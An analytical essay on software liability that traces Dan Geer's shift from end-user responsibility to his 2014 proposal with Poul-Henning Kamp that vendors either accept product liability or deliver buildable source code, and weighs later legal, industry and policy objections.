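# Dan Geer on Software Liability: Make Vendors Pay for Harm or Hand Over the Source Code

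## Why software vendors rarely pay for harm, and Geer's early case for making users responsible

Software liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that a defective or insecure program causes. In the United States, vendors (the people and companies that supply software) have seldom had this duty. Most of the losses fall on users and on other people whom intruders attack from users' machines.

Dan Geer, an American security analyst with a doctorate in biostatistics, has spent much of his career asking who should bear those losses. He co-wrote *CyberInsecurity* (2003), a paper on the danger of nearly everyone running the same Microsoft operating system, and eWeek reported that he lost his job over its central claim. He later became chief information security officer at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies. By 2014 he was recommending product liability for software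 companies (Clausing and Bhargava, 2016, *Dan Geer Revisits 2014 BlackHat Recommendations*), but ten years earlier he was talking about the liability of users.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

In the United States, negligence law covers harm that no special rule addresses. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused the harm. A vendor that shipped a program with no security testing might be negligent, while one that tested carefully and missed an obscure flaw probably would not be. The law requires reasonable conduct. As the lawyer Michael Scher (2013) points out in *Setting the Stage for a Software Liability Discussion*, following industry practice does not always meet that standard, because a court can find the practice itself unreasonable.

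Strict liability does not depend on whether the maker was careless. Product liability, the law that makes sellers and makers pay for harm from defective products, largely works this way. Once the claimant shows a defect and a harm it caused, the maker generally has to pay, so the dispute is over what counts as a defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, and it counts even if the maker took every possible care. A design defect exists where a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the maker's failure to use it left the product not reasonably safe. Missing instructions or warnings can also make a product defective. Because the test for design defects depends on what is reasonable, even strict liability would not automatically make a vendor pay for every bug.

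Software inside a physical product already falls under these rules. If faulty code makes a microwave oven catch fire, Scher explains, the court treats the case as an oven failure, and the manufacturer and its software supplier settle who pays under their own contract. The rules have mostly not been applied to software licensed on its own.

### How vendors avoid paying

The vendor's first protection is the disclaimer, a licence term by which it refuses responsibility for what its software does. Geer (2010), in *Cybersecurity and National Policy*, summarised these licences as "It is not our fault." One Microsoft licence excluded damages for lost business and capped any remaining liability at the price the customer had paid, as quoted in a reader's comment on *More on End-User Liability* (2004), a blog post by the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten. Disclaimers can remove most liability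 for negligence, though generally not for reckless or wilfully harmful conduct. A large corporate customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a consumer has to accept the licence or go without the software.

US courts have usually let this stand. Jane Chong's *Bad Code* (2013), a five-part series on software liability, explains why. The commercial code that the states share rests on freedom of contract and assumes that buyer and seller have roughly equal bargaining power, and since about the mid-1990s courts have applied that assumption to mass-market licences. (Scher, however, reports that some jurisdictions refuse to enforce such terms.) Users of free services may have no contract claim because they paid nothing. After hackers posted 6.5 million scrambled LinkedIn passwords, a federal court in California dismissed the users' suit partly because paying members had the same privacy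 policy as everyone else and so had not shown that they paid for security. Judges have also tended to blame only the hacker for a break-in, which makes it hard to prove that the vendor caused the loss.

A claimant who gets past the disclaimer still faces the economic loss rule. It limits claims in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract, to bodily injury or damage to other property, but insecure software mostly causes people to lose money or data. In *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court reasoned that a manufacturer is well placed to bear the cost of unexpected injuries and spread it through its prices, but that buyer and seller can divide a purely financial risk between themselves by agreeing on a lower price for a weaker warranty. In 2000 a Texas court applied the rule to reject negligence claims by Hou-Tex, an oil and gas company that accused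 a software firm of failing to warn it about a bug and fix it.

Chong objects that the rule assumes a bargain that ordinary software users never get to negotiate. The rule has also let judges avoid deciding whether vendors owe anyone a duty to write reasonably secure code. Disappointed customers who cannot recover under tort law have to rely on the contract, which contains a disclaimer.

### Harm to strangers

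Much of the harm from insecure computers falls on people who never accepted a licence. Felten gave an example in a May 2004 post, *Should End-Users Be Liable for Security Breaches?* An intruder takes over Alice's computer and uses it to send 100,000 spam messages. Each takes five cents' worth of its recipient's time to delete, so the total harm is $5,000. No victim has lost more than a few cents, which is too little to sue over. Even if the victims banded together, finding Alice and taking her to court would cost far more than $5,000.

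Economists call such harm an external cost because it falls on someone other than the person whose decision led to it. Alice has a reason to protect her own files but little reason to spend money protecting strangers from the spam her machine sends, and many people in her position don't even install updates. Making her liable for the strangers' losses would give her a reason to prevent those too. Felten credited Eric Rescorla, another security researcher, with this argument and with the caution that a rational owner will accept the break-ins and pay for the harm if securing the machine costs more than all the harm it would prevent.

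Geer had noticed the same problem in his comments on a draft US cybersecurity strategy, where he wrote that markets are likely to fail "whenever risk is diffuse and deferrable". Spam from hijacked home computers is an example of a very diffuse risk.

### Prediction or advocacy

Felten's post responded to a talk by Geer at the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security. The workshop took place on 13–14 May 2004 at the University of Minnesota, according to *Economics of Information Security*, an introduction to a selection of its papers. Felten, relying on Rescorla's account of the talk, wrote that Geer "predicted (or possibly advocated)" liability for end users whose compromised machines harm others.

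Geer's slides lean towards prediction. In one, which a reader quoted beneath Felten's post, he sees a "high likelihood" that short-term discussion of liability would treat "patch-state as a proxy for culpability", meaning that people would judge a computer's owner by whether the owner had installed the vendor's fixes. Geer used the same wording that August in *Metrics, Economics, and Shared Risk at the National Scale* (2004), a talk at a USENIX security conference. He was thinking mainly of large organisations, and compared their unpatched machines to an unfenced swimming pool, which American law calls an attractive nuisance. None of this is a recommendation that courts charge home users. But in a later slide from the August talk, Geer raises the question of whether people should at some point have to prove their competence before operating powerful connected computers, which a reader could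 fairly take as advocacy.

In the same talk, Geer said that nobody can patch their way to safety, and his model of patching gives a good reason to distrust it as a test of fault. He treated patching like radioactive decay: in each half-life, half of the remaining unpatched machines get the repair. If the half-life is *h*, the share still exposed after time *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). Publishing a patch also starts a race, since attackers study it to find the flaw it repairs. With a half-life of one month and attackers who need three months, about 12% of machines are still exposed when the attack comes. With a half-life of three months and attackers who need a week, 94% are. In the second case, a court that treated failure to patch as carelessness would find almost everybody careless, including people who had only a few days to act.

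### "The worst choice, except for all the others"

By April 2010 Geer was plainly advocating user responsibility. *Cybersecurity and National Policy*, published in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, lists personal responsibility among the essentials of any national policy, arguing that central action can only do so much in a decentralised world. Geer pointed to breaches through holes for which patches had been available for more than a year, and to scans showing that most home machines were compromised. He wrote that if he left his guns unlocked and someone used them in a crime, he would at the very least have some explaining to do. He considered an infected computer a weapon too, and asked whose job it was, if not the user's, to keep it from becoming an "unwitting accomplice to constant crime".

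He gave one reason against each alternative:

- Internet service providers could filter out attacks, but only by inspecting everyone's traffic in fine detail.
- Software manufacturers could answer for their products, but the country would soon need a digital equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that regulates medicines, to set standards of safety and efficacy.
- Government could take charge, but a driver's licence for the internet would have to follow.

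Personal responsibility was therefore "the worst choice, except for all the others."

These reasons all reflect a ranking that Geer states at the end of the essay, where he puts freedom above security and security above convenience. He thought each alternative would put an inspector or a licensing office between people and their computers. The essay calls vendors' licences "an outrage" in need of fixing, but Geer feared that regulating software quality would drive the business to China. He did not have much hope for his own answer either, because he doubted there was the political will to make personal culpability serious enough to change behaviour.

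The essay also argues for making users responsible without saying who could sue a careless user, for how much, or what care would be enough. Geer's case against holding vendors responsible is weaker than his case against holding service providers responsible, because it applies much more to advance regulation of software than to lawsuits. A provider can't filter out attacks without inspecting traffic in some way. But under ordinary product liability, a court can make a manufacturer pay after a defective product causes harm, even if no agency approved the product beforehand.

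### Felten, Schneier and Chong

Felten's spam example is a problem for any version of user responsibility that depends on lawsuits. In the follow-up post, he defended the idea against some easier objections. He argued that whoever was best placed to prevent the harm should pay for it, and that this could be Alice even if she could do very little, as long as the victim could do less. Novices could hire help, and insurance could spread the risk of a ruinous bill. Insurers might also charge more to people who ran a risky operating system. Higher premiums would put some pressure back on vendors, but only if customers could easily switch, and Geer himself put Windows' market share at 94% in his slides. Felten still expected much of the harm, perhaps most of it, to go uncompensated because investigation and enforcement cost too much. In a third post on his blog, Freedom to Tinker, he concluded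 that experts understood too little about who could best prevent which attacks to justify changing the rules for users.

One reader complained that Felten had avoided blaming the real culprits, the people who wrote the software. The security writer Bruce Schneier made that case at length the following year in *Liabilities and Software Vulnerabilities* (2005). Schneier argued that a vendor weighs the cost of securing its code against the cost of leaving it insecure, and that the cost of insecurity is too low as long as other people pay for the failures. If users can sue, that cost rises and the vendor has a reason to spend more on security. Prices would rise too, but users already pay for insecurity through protective products, consultants and losses. When readers protested that nobody can write perfect code, Schneier replied that holding vendors 100% liable would be ridiculous, but so was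 holding them 0% liable, and that courts should work out the reasonable amount in between. In 2008 Schneier again said that not all liability for security flaws should fall on the vendor.

Schneier's mechanism does not fully cover Felten's example. When users sue, the vendor pays for the users' losses, but the people deleting Alice's spam are not the vendor's customers. Their losses remain external to the vendor unless they can sue it directly, or can recover from Alice and she can recover from the vendor. Vendor liability does make suing more worthwhile, however. If one flaw opened ten thousand computers like Alice's, the harm would total $50 million, and victims could sue one defendant who might be able to pay instead of ten thousand who are expensive to find. Scher notes that product liability cases generally proceed as class actions because one defect affects many people in a similar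 way. The victims would still have to connect the spam to the flaw, which could be hard.

Chong directly challenged Geer's 2010 passage. She had already argued in her series that users are badly placed to carry the burden because they often don't feel the harm their machines do, don't understand the risk, and can't judge a program's security before it has become the standard. She cited a Skype-commissioned survey of about 350,000 people, in which 40% of adults did not update their software when prompted. That evidence weakens the case for relying on users, though it doesn't address Geer's complaint about the alternatives.

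Chong replied that Geer had treated security as something only one party could be responsible for. People look after their own physical safety and still expect restaurants not to poison them and the police to patrol. She wrote that Geer saw liability as "a big red button", when it could be adjusted in many ways. A service provider could have a narrow duty to respond to traffic that suggests an attack in progress, without reading everything its customers send. Vendors' duties could depend on what the software is for, with stricter rules for code in aircraft or power plants than for ordinary commercial programs. Courts could judge a vendor by how it developed and repaired its software rather than by the number of flaws, which may mostly reflect how popular the program is.

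The point about sharing seems right, and it removes the forced choice on which Geer's conclusion rested. The red button is less fair to Geer, who had called for fixing the licences and had written that there were "many options for liability". Grading duties also doesn't remove his worry about a regulator, because somebody still has to write the stricter standards for critical software and decide what counts as good practice for the rest. Chong conceded that reliably demonstrating negligence was "the tricky part".

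Chong based responsibility partly on access to the source code, the human-readable text of a program. She thought that people who receive the code should bear responsibility for what they run, because they can examine and change it. If a vendor keeps its code closed, it controls the software's security, so she thought the vendor should answer for it. Geer made much the same distinction central to the proposal he presented in 2014.

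## The 2014 proposal: accept liability or deliver the source code

Poul-Henning Kamp, a Danish programmer who had been one of the main developers of the FreeBSD operating system, first published the proposal as a column in the magazine *ACM Queue* in September 2011. In *Outlining a World Where Software Makers Are Liable For Flaws*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, CowboyRobot quoted Kamp's complaint that virus scanners were a "security circus" and his warning that people were close to going back to pen and paper for their important secrets.

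Geer (2014) presented the scheme in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, his keynote speech to the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 6 August 2014. He described it as a "strawman proposal" from himself and Kamp, a rough draft for others to attack. The speech made ten policy recommendations, and Geer warned that none was fully formed and that he might well change his mind after hearing the objections. Much of the passage on liability follows Kamp's column closely.

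### The three clauses

Clause 0 leaves deliberate harm, such as a vendor hiding spyware in its program, to criminal law. The rest of the scheme covers only unintended damage. Geer listed sloppy coding, insufficient testing, cost cutting, incomplete documentation and plain incompetence among the causes.

Clause 1 is the source-code option. A vendor that takes it owes no more than a refund for unintended damage, but must deliver complete source code under a licence that lets the customer disable any function or piece of code. The customer must be able to build the working program from that source, because anyone who removes code has to rebuild the program from what is left. Some vendors could not meet this condition. Elsewhere in the speech, Geer asserted that the makers of cheap home routers could no longer build their own products' software from source.

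Customers could switch off parts of the program but would get no right to change how the rest of it works. Geer said that he chose the word "disabling" very carefully. The aim was to let people get rid of code they did not want or trust, which takes much less from the vendor than a right to modify the program would. The vendor keeps all its other copyrights, and its licence can still require confidentiality or tie the program to particular hardware. Open-source licences let anyone modify the code and share it. If an accounting program had a remote-support feature that let the vendor's staff log in, a firm that distrusted the feature could build the program without it, but could not rewrite it to be safer. If the accounting code itself had a flaw, the firm would have to wait for the vendor to fix it or stop using the program.

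The refund limit applies even if the customer never opens the source files. Geer did not explain why, but a vendor can't control whether anybody reads the code. If the limit depended on reading it, customers could keep their right to sue by leaving the files unopened.

The 2011 wording of Clause 1, which Schneier (2011) reproduced in his blog post *An Interesting Software Liability Proposal*, sets the same two conditions. Geer's explanation adds a bill of materials, which the explanation Schneier quoted does not mention. This is a list of the program's components and where each came from, and Geer compared it to the ingredients list on processed food. Kamp had written that a delay before the law took effect "would make sense", while Geer said that one was required. Both limited the delay to five years.

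Clause 2 makes every other vendor liable for "whatever damage" its software causes "when it is used normally". Geer left the meaning of normal use to legislatures and courts but gave an example. A salesperson from a long-standing supplier brings you product documentation on a USB key, and you plug it in and copy the files. This should never make your computer join a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), send out your credit card number or copy your design documents to the supplier. If it does, Geer said, the operating system is defective.

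Somebody, possibly the supplier, must have put malicious software on that key, and Clause 0 would leave that person to the criminal courts. Geer would still hold the operating system's vendor liable because its product let the attack succeed. That would be a big change, since American judges have tended to blame only the hacker. For Clause 2 to work as Geer wanted, a legislature would also have to override the economic loss rule, because the harms in his example are losses of data, money and control.

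Clause 2 also lacks the word "defect". Geer described it as normal product liability, which applies to cars, blenders, chainsaws and hot coffee. In a comment on Schneier's post, the law professor James Grimmelmann pointed out that the makers of those things pay only when the product is defective. Geer probably meant to keep that requirement, since his example ends by calling the operating system defective.

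### What the choice is worth to a vendor

If a vendor sold a $200 program to 10,000 firms and a flaw in it cost each firm $5,000, the losses would total $50 million. Under Clause 1, the vendor would refund at most $200 to each firm, or $2 million in total, and the firms would bear the other $48 million. Under Clause 2, the vendor could owe the whole $50 million if every firm had used the program normally and could prove its case.

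Suppose the vendor had estimated before release that there was a one-in-ten chance of such a flaw. Its expected bill would be $200,000 under Clause 1 and $5 million under Clause 2. If it cared only about money, it would hand over the source code as long as doing so cost less than the $4.8 million difference, for instance in sales lost to competitors who learned from the code.

The choice also affects how much the vendor has reason to spend on security. Preventing the flaw would be worth up to $5 million to the vendor under Clause 2, but the threat of refunds under Clause 1 would justify only $200,000. Under Clause 1, better security would have to come mainly from customers who disable risky parts, or from vendors who are embarrassed to let outsiders see bad code. Geer expected some "nasty surprises" in the short run as more people saw poorly built source code.

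### Free software and people who never bought the program

Geer said that Clause 1 obviously covers free and open-source software and leaves its situation unchanged. Because a free program has no price to refund, volunteers who publish their code would owe nothing for unintended damage. But he expected them to be clear about how much care they had taken, and to keep the code and the tools for building it available indefinitely. In a 2012 comment on LWN, a Linux news site, a programmer said he had been ready to declare that such a law would make him publish everything anonymously, until he saw that the liability Kamp proposed applied only to closed-source software.

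Someone who gives away a program without its source code would face full liability, because Clause 2 applies "in any other case", even if the program is free. Yet Geer's general principle was that people who make money selling something should do it well or answer for the trouble it causes, which would spare a hobbyist who charges nothing. Geer also didn't explain what a refund would mean for a program funded by advertising.

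The refund limit is harder to defend when the injured person was never a customer. In Felten's example, if the operating system on Alice's computer came with its source code, a literal reading of Clause 1 would leave the recipients of the spam with nothing, because they had paid the vendor nothing. In *Software Liability Laws*, a 2011 reply to Kamp, Ganssle imagined a hybrid car whose brakes fail because of a software error. The failure might kill five people, but the manufacturer would owe only the price of the car because it had supplied the source code on a disk. Geer did not say whether his scheme would replace the existing law on software inside physical products.

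The argument for the refund limit is that customers who have the source code can protect themselves. The people deleting Alice's spam never received the code and could not disable anything. So the argument supports limiting what customers can claim, but not stopping strangers from suing for their full losses. A legislature could write Clause 1 to limit only customers' claims and still let vendors choose between accepting liability and delivering the source code.

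### Geer's reasons

Geer's main argument was about trust. Most people will trust a house built by a skilled professional they have never met, even one long dead. Geer attributed this trust to the penalties for shoddy work, which go back at least to the Code of Hammurabi of about 1750 BC. The law he quoted imposed death on a builder whose badly constructed house collapsed and killed its owner. Software buyers also depend on strangers' work, but those strangers face no comparable penalty. The comparison supports Clause 2 better than Clause 1, because the law made no exception for a builder who had handed over the plans.

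He took the point about depending on strangers from Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system. In a lecture published in 1984, Thompson described an attack using a compiler, the program that turns source code into working software. An altered compiler could insert a secret way into the software it built and pass the trick on to new versions of itself, and nobody would find it by reading the source code of either. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself. Geer inferred that there is "no technical escape" and that people need the law behind them, as they do with houses. But the attack is also a problem for the source-code option, because customers who inspect a program's source and build it themselves still have to trust their own compiler.

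Geer also said that religion and software were the only two products that product liability did not cover, and that software should not stay exempt for much longer. This claim is too broad, because product liability does cover software built into physical products.

Geer's practical complaint was that users can't see whether they need to protect themselves and have no recourse if they are unprotected. Under the proposal, they could inspect the source code under Clause 1 or sue under Clause 2. Geer said he and Kamp preferred self-protection and fast recovery, so the proposal keeps some of his earlier emphasis on users. Peters (2014), in *Dan Geer Touts Liability Policies For Software Vulnerabilities*, reported that some of Geer's suggestions would shift much of the responsibility for security to developers of vulnerable software. That is true under Clause 2, but a customer who accepts source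 code under Clause 1 bears almost all of a large loss.

Geer expected software companies to warn that such a law would mean the end of computing as we know it. He answered with a line from Kamp's column: "Yes, please! That was exactly the idea."

### Internet providers and abandoned software

In the same speech, Geer offered internet service providers a similar choice. A provider could charge different prices for different content but would then be responsible for any content that did harm. Or it could have the protections of a common carrier, a business that carries everyone's traffic and is not responsible for its contents. In that case it could neither inspect the traffic nor act on its contents. Geer wanted providers, rather than an agency, to make the choice, and he thought regulators could learn from the results for each group.

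Geer's choices for software vendors and internet providers both tie responsibility to control over information. Vendors are liable for what a program does if they stop customers from looking inside it, while providers become liable for the traffic they carry by inspecting it. Neither choice requires an official to approve software or read traffic in advance, which fits Geer's 2010 ranking of freedom above security. But the choice given to providers offers users less, because a common carrier only has to leave their traffic alone, while a vendor that avoids liability has to give its customers a means of protecting themselves.

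For abandoned software, Geer wanted a stronger remedy than Clause 1. He said a company that abandons a code base should have to make it open source, so that other people could write the repairs the vendor had stopped supplying. He treated the end of security updates as abandonment, and gave the examples of Windows XP and versions 10.5 and earlier of Apple's desktop system, which many people were still running. Geer pointed out that owners already lose other kinds of property through neglect. Someone can eventually claim a car left on the street, the state takes over abandoned bank accounts, and a company that stops using a trademark can lose it to others.

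One alternative to opening abandoned code was to make vendors keep supporting old products, which Geer called the "legalistic, regulatory position". Another was to expect automatic updates to solve the problem. Geer doubted they would, and he worried that the US court that approves secret surveillance could order a special update to one person's phone to gather evidence. He called opening the code "the worst option, except for all the others", which is nearly what he had said about personal responsibility four years earlier.

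The rule would not rescue every abandoned product. If router manufacturers really can't build their own software any more, others won't immediately be able to build it from the published source either. Geer also left open whether a vendor would remain liable for old software after releasing the code.

### Later versions, 2016 to 2026

When Clausing and Bhargava asked Geer in December 2016 whether his recommendations had made progress, he could not name a law, any money or a new organisation, but he saw wider recognition that something substantial had to be done. His examples, neither of which would make vendors liable, were a Senate bill to give electricity systems some non-digital controls and the growing pressure on public companies to disclose breaches.

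Attackers had recently hijacked internet-connected security cameras to flood other systems with traffic, and Geer also said that consumers could not prevent this kind of misuse of what they own. He explained that you probably won't face consequences if a robber uses your stolen car, but you might if the robber uses a handgun you left on the porch. He considered computers closer to the car. In 2010 he had compared an infected computer to an unlocked gun, so his view seems to have changed, though he didn't say so. He added that internet providers "have to take some responsibility", which sounds firmer than his 2014 proposal, which let a provider avoid liability by not inspecting traffic.

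In a column he wrote without Geer and first published in 2021, Kamp (2022) repeated his call for product liability and said that professional liability for IT workers was also "way overdue". He was writing soon after criminals used ransomware to lock up computers at Colonial Pipeline, a major US fuel supplier, and demand payment. He compared IT with plumbing, where toilets have to meet product standards and the people who install them need a licence. Danish law regulated 129 occupations, including some in pet shops and taxidermy, but none in IT. Kamp thought that IT engineers should have to show proof of training and liability insurance, and that people should be able to sue them when they fail. This would cover harm that the 2011 clauses miss, such as when an incompetent administrator sets up a sound program badly.

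In his 2026 farewell column, *Goodbye, and Thanks for All the Bikesheds!*, Kamp predicted that users of open-source software would end up able to read the code and perhaps build it, but only if they changed nothing. He hoped to be wrong. In Clause 1, Geer had asked closed-source vendors for only a little more, the same access plus a right to disable.

Geer returned to liability in late 2024, in The Cipher Brief's *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer*. Teresa Shea, a former director of signals intelligence at the National Security Agency, asked what he would recommend to the incoming president. He said that progress on liability would be good, and that he remained astonished that every end-user licence seemed to put "It's not our fault" above everything else. He said this "cannot stand". He did not revisit the three clauses, but he suggested clinical trials of medicines as a model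 for introducing new software gradually, while admitting that such trials are neither cheap nor voluntary. In 2010 he had given the prospect of a digital Food and Drug Administration as his reason for not holding software manufacturers responsible. He had not worked out how software trials would run, and his advice to the president included Calvin Coolidge's remark that killing bad bills is much more important than passing good ones.

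## Objections from industry and engineers, and what lawmakers have done

Much of the criticism of Geer's proposal applies to any law that makes vendors pay for harm, and so to Clause 2, which makes vendors fully liable if they keep their code closed. Other objections apply to Clause 1, the source-code option, and would still matter if everyone agreed that vendors should be liable.

### Objections to any vendor liability

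Programmers often point out that all software has flaws, and conclude that a liability law would put every vendor in court. Legal scholars worry that nobody has agreed which flaws are unacceptable. The law professor Bryan Choi describes the disagreement in *Tainted Source Code* (2025). Some scholars think courts can apply a standard of reasonable care to software. Others would start by holding vendors liable only for obviously unacceptable conduct, and a third group thinks software practices vary too much even for that.

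Jim Dempsey, a specialist in cybersecurity law, proposed a way to decide which flaws a vendor should be liable for, in a paper that Schneier summarised in *On Software Liabilities* (2024). Dempsey found that warranty, negligence, product liability and certification all lead to the same question: "How buggy is too buggy?" Existing guides to secure development don't answer it, because they describe how a vendor should work rather than what the finished program must be like. Dempsey starts with the program, much as a building code starts with the building. A vendor would always be liable for easy flaws that it should have found and fixed. Lawmakers could identify these using existing definitions, such as the list of common weaknesses that the MITRE Corporation keeps under a government contract. At the other extreme are flaws so obscure that nobody could reasonably expect the vendor to find them.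 Courts would deal with the flaws in between, and a safe harbour would limit liability for vendors who had followed good practices.

A minimum standard is hard to define by listing types of flaws. Robert Thau, commenting on Schneier's post, pointed out that understanding a type of flaw doesn't mean you can find every case of it. One website may pass whatever a visitor types straight to its database as a command, which any competent tester would notice. In another, the same weakness may appear only after an unusual series of steps. A legislature could make vendors liable for both, but it couldn't justify liability for the second by saying the flaw was easy to avoid.

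A different problem with the safe harbour is that good procedures don't guarantee secure software. *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Hamin, Brackett and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, notes that Microsoft promotes secure development practices and has still had severe incidents caused by flawed design. Choi adds that current standards let vendors decide how much to do, and that the result is often paperwork. This is a good reason to keep Dempsey's minimum outside the safe harbour, so that a vendor can't excuse an elementary flaw by showing that it followed the right procedures.

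The law firm Alston & Bird (2023) expected industry to object that a breach rarely has a single cause. Schneier had answered this in 2003 by comparing breaches to car accidents, where courts work out who should pay even when several drivers, the design of the road and the weather all contributed. Unapplied patches are a harder case, because the vendor has offered a repair that the customer hasn't installed. But if the vendor's liability ended the day it published a patch, customers would bear the loss before most of them could install it, at least under the slower patching assumptions in Geer's own model.

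Even if a vendor is clearly at fault, the damages could be ruinous. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, gives the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that sent a faulty update to millions of devices. Every customer runs the same code, so one fault can harm them all at once, and the losses can exceed the vendor's annual revenue within hours. Most of these losses are financial, and they spread to people who never dealt with the vendor, such as those affected by grounded flights. Bankrupting CrowdStrike could also make everyone less secure, because it has about 20% of the market for software that protects individual computers, and four companies have more than half.

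One obvious answer is to cap liability. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to study cyber defence, proposed a cap of 15% of the vendor's annual revenue. Musser points out that the commission didn't make clear whether the cap applied to each claimant or to all of them together. Suppose a flaw costs 100 firms $1 million each, and the vendor's annual revenue is $20 million, so that the cap is $3 million. If the cap applies to each claimant, each claim falls below it and the vendor owes the full $100 million. If it applies to the total, the first three firms to win their cases could take all the money, so everybody would rush to sue.

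Musser would let the vendor turn the lawsuits into one compulsory class action, in which a court would divide a limited fund among all the victims. With a fund of $3 million, each of the 100 firms might get $30,000. This would save the vendor and treat the victims equally, but the victims would recover only 3% of their losses. Musser would also set the fund as a percentage of annual profits, so a vendor that was losing money might pay nothing.

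He also considers letting only a vendor's own customers sue. New York's highest court took this approach when a tenant fell on the stairs during a blackout and sued the electricity company Con Edison. The court held that the company owed a duty only to people who had a contract with it. In software, this rule would bar many of the remote claims, but it would also bar claims by the people in Felten's example who had to delete spam sent from Alice's hijacked computer. Harm to strangers was one of the main reasons for wanting liability.

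Geer's scheme already lets a vendor avoid ruin by choosing Clause 1, but the vendor has to choose before anything goes wrong.

*Move Over, Software Developers* (2023), published by the technology news site Techdirt, opposes the idea of legal duties about how to write code. It argues that programs are a form of writing, full of expressive choices, and that the First Amendment therefore limits the government's power to dictate them. It also argues that lawsuits could be worse than a regulator, because a regulator can apply one set of criteria, while many claimants and courts will each read the law in their own way. A safe harbour is of little use if a vendor has to go through an expensive trial to prove that it qualifies. The article predicts that large companies might cope, but small ones and volunteers would stop writing software, leaving users with less choice.

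Choi thinks the speech argument fails in most ordinary cases, though he would protect academics who publish code as part of their research. Clause 2 is also less vulnerable to this argument than a list of approved practices would be, because it makes vendors pay for what a program does when run and lets them decide how to write it. The objection about cost is stronger. Small vendors could limit their liability cheaply by delivering source code, but they might still have to go to court over whether that code was complete and buildable.

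BSA, a trade association for software companies, has asked for limits on liability. It told a US government agency that such limits could be "a very effective tool to promote increased cybersecurity" without using scarce public money, and described them as a sliding scale with complete immunity at one end. But a limit on liability rewards good security only if vendors would otherwise have to pay, and at present they rarely do. In May 2024, Inside Cybersecurity's *Software group sees opportunity to engage with ONCD, Congress on liability protections* reported that BSA was eager to work with the White House on protections for vendors. According to the summary on Lawfare's *Security by Design* page, Steve Lipner, co-author of a book on secure development, considers tort liability the wrong approach and would instead have vendors be open about how they build their software.

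### Objections to the source-code option

Ganssle, an engineer who writes about software built into devices, replied to Kamp's 2011 column that most customers could do nothing with source code because they lack the skills to understand it, and that people with the skills lack the time and tools. Likewise, he said, he couldn't test his blood-pressure pills for purity even if Novartis gave him the formula and a mass spectrometer, and printing the formula on the leaflet doesn't excuse the company for a bad batch.

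A large firm could hire someone to read the code, and one skilled reader could warn everyone else. But Clause 1 allows the vendor to require confidentiality, which could prevent the warning. Experience with open-source software, which anyone can read and discuss, isn't very encouraging either. Choi cites an audit of 1,067 codebases, in which 96% contained open-source code and 74% had high-risk vulnerabilities. In 14%, some vulnerabilities were more than ten years old.

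Readers of source code do sometimes catch the problem, as happened with XZ Utils, a free compression tool installed on hundreds of millions of computers. For years a single unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. From 2021 someone using the name JiaT75 gained his trust by contributing to the project, while other accounts pressed him to hand over control. In February 2024 JiaT75 issued an update containing a hidden way into users' machines. Another volunteer, Andres Freund, discovered it before it had spread widely, which Choi attributes to both his keen eye and luck. Under Clause 1 the refund limit would have applied whether or not anyone had caught the problem, so Ganssle is right that access to the code does not justify leaving ordinary customers with the loss.

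Ganssle also saw a way around the refund limit. If a company knowingly chooses a sloppy development process, a court might treat the resulting bugs as intentional. Clause 0 would then apply, and disclosing the source code would not protect the company. Geer clearly meant sloppy coding to count as unintentional, since he listed it among the causes of unintended damage, but a legislature would have to make that explicit.

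Choi himself objects to Geer's exemption for volunteers who give away open-source code. He compares them to people who donate food or blood. Courts did not traditionally excuse donors for being charitable, and legislatures later settled on negligence or gross negligence as the test. Choi would hold code donors to a standard of either professional negligence or gross negligence, both of which are harder for a claimant to prove than ordinary negligence. He would also require hosting platforms such as GitHub to make contributions easier to trace. Meyers and Gibert (2024) likewise argued against a complete exemption.

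Hamin and colleagues reply that the threat of lawsuits would drive away volunteers, including those who contribute security fixes. A project may also have hundreds of contributors, which makes it hard to know whom to sue. Hamin's group would have commercial vendors check the open-source code they use. Choi considers this impractical as a complete solution, citing an estimate that the average Java application depends on 148 outside components, which together change about 1,500 times a year.

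The XZ Utils case shows the danger more clearly than it supports suing people who donate code. Nobody knows who JiaT75 was, and Collin was an unpaid volunteer who might have handed over the project sooner if he had feared a lawsuit. Choi's plan for hosting platforms looks more promising, because there are few of them and they are easy to find. His criticism does expose a gap in Geer's scheme. A vendor could build a volunteer's faulty code into a commercial product, deliver the source and owe only a refund. Neither the vendor nor the volunteer would then have much financial reason to check the code.

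### Where opinion lies

Hamin and colleagues surveyed 123 writings on software liability from 1967 to 2023. Two readers recorded whether each one endorsed, criticised or simply mentioned various ways of designing a law. Ordinary product liability came up in 97 and negligence in 95, and the debate between them remains unsettled. More writings endorsed product liability than negligence, but more also criticised it. Of the 86 writings that discussed both, only seven endorsed both.

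The surveyed writings agreed more on other points. Most that discussed types of harm favored making vendors liable for financial as well as physical harm, as Clause 2 requires. Of the 47 that mentioned secure development standards, 34 favored making them part of the law. Only nine mentioned open-source programmers, and none favored making them liable. That supports Geer's treatment of volunteers, but nine is a small number, and Choi published his case for liability after the survey.

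Hamin and colleagues warn that their sample isn't representative. Some of their comparisons also seem to use the 171 writings they first collected instead of the final 123. Their list of possible designs doesn't include disclosing source code in exchange for limited liability, so the survey is evidence about Clause 2 and about volunteers, but not about the choice Geer wanted to give commercial vendors.

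### The 2023 US strategy

The Biden White House promised in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 to work with Congress on a law making vendors liable for insecure software. The law would stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, and would set higher standards for software in high-risk uses. A safe harbour would protect companies that developed and maintained their products securely. The White House did not want to hold open-source programmers responsible when their components end up in commercial products.

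Like Geer's proposal, this plan is meant to curb disclaimers and spare volunteers. But a commercial vendor would earn protection by following good practices, and publishing its code would not be enough.

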